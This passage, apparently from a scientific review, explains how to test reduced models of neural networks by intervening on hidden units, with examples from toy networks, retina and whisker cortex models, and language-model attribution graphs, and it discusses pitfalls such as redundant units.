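Researchers can distinguish between models that give the same responses by changing a part of the full network. They pick a hidden part, use each reduced model to predict the effect of setting it to some value, then make the same change in the full network and compare the results. In the example with two identical units, let both be 1, so that the output is 2. Silencing h₁ in the network lowers the output to 1. The model 2h₁ predicts 0 and the model 2h₂ predicts 2, so both are wrong.

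Changing the parts that the reduced model leaves out is just as important. If the three-channel account of the missing flash is right, silencing the other five channels in the full retina network should leave the burst and its timing nearly intact. Silencing channel 6 should weaken the burst most at slow rhythms, where channel 2 contributes little. In a real retina, the channel 6 test would require blocking one type of ON bipolar cell while leaving the other working.

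Bast and colleagues compared one such prediction with earlier experiments. A group of cells at the border of cortical layers 5 and 6 provides much of the input when a neighbouring whisker moves. When the researchers removed this group's response to touch from the reduced models, the responses to all whiskers weakened, especially those to neighbouring whiskers. They had previously found the same narrowing of responses across whiskers in the detailed simulation and in rats.

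For language models, Ameisen and colleagues added or subtracted the direction of a transcoder unit in the original network and checked whether other units and the output changed as the attribution graph predicted. The effects generally agreed qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations. The open-source program *circuit-tracer* lets other researchers run similar tests by setting transcoder units to chosen values. These tests matter more here than in the other cases because the error corrections make the replacement model match the original network exactly until someone changes something.

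Interventions can mislead too. If a network outputs max(h₁, h₂) and both units are 1, silencing either one has no effect, and a researcher who tests them singly would conclude that neither matters. Only silencing both shows that the response depends on them. It therefore helped that Cowley and colleagues removed filters from the dot detector in growing groups as well as singly, although they did this in the compact model and not in the network it imitates. Setting a unit to zero may also put the network into a state that no real input produces. A gentler change is to give the unit its value from a different input, so that at least the unit's own value occurs in normal use.
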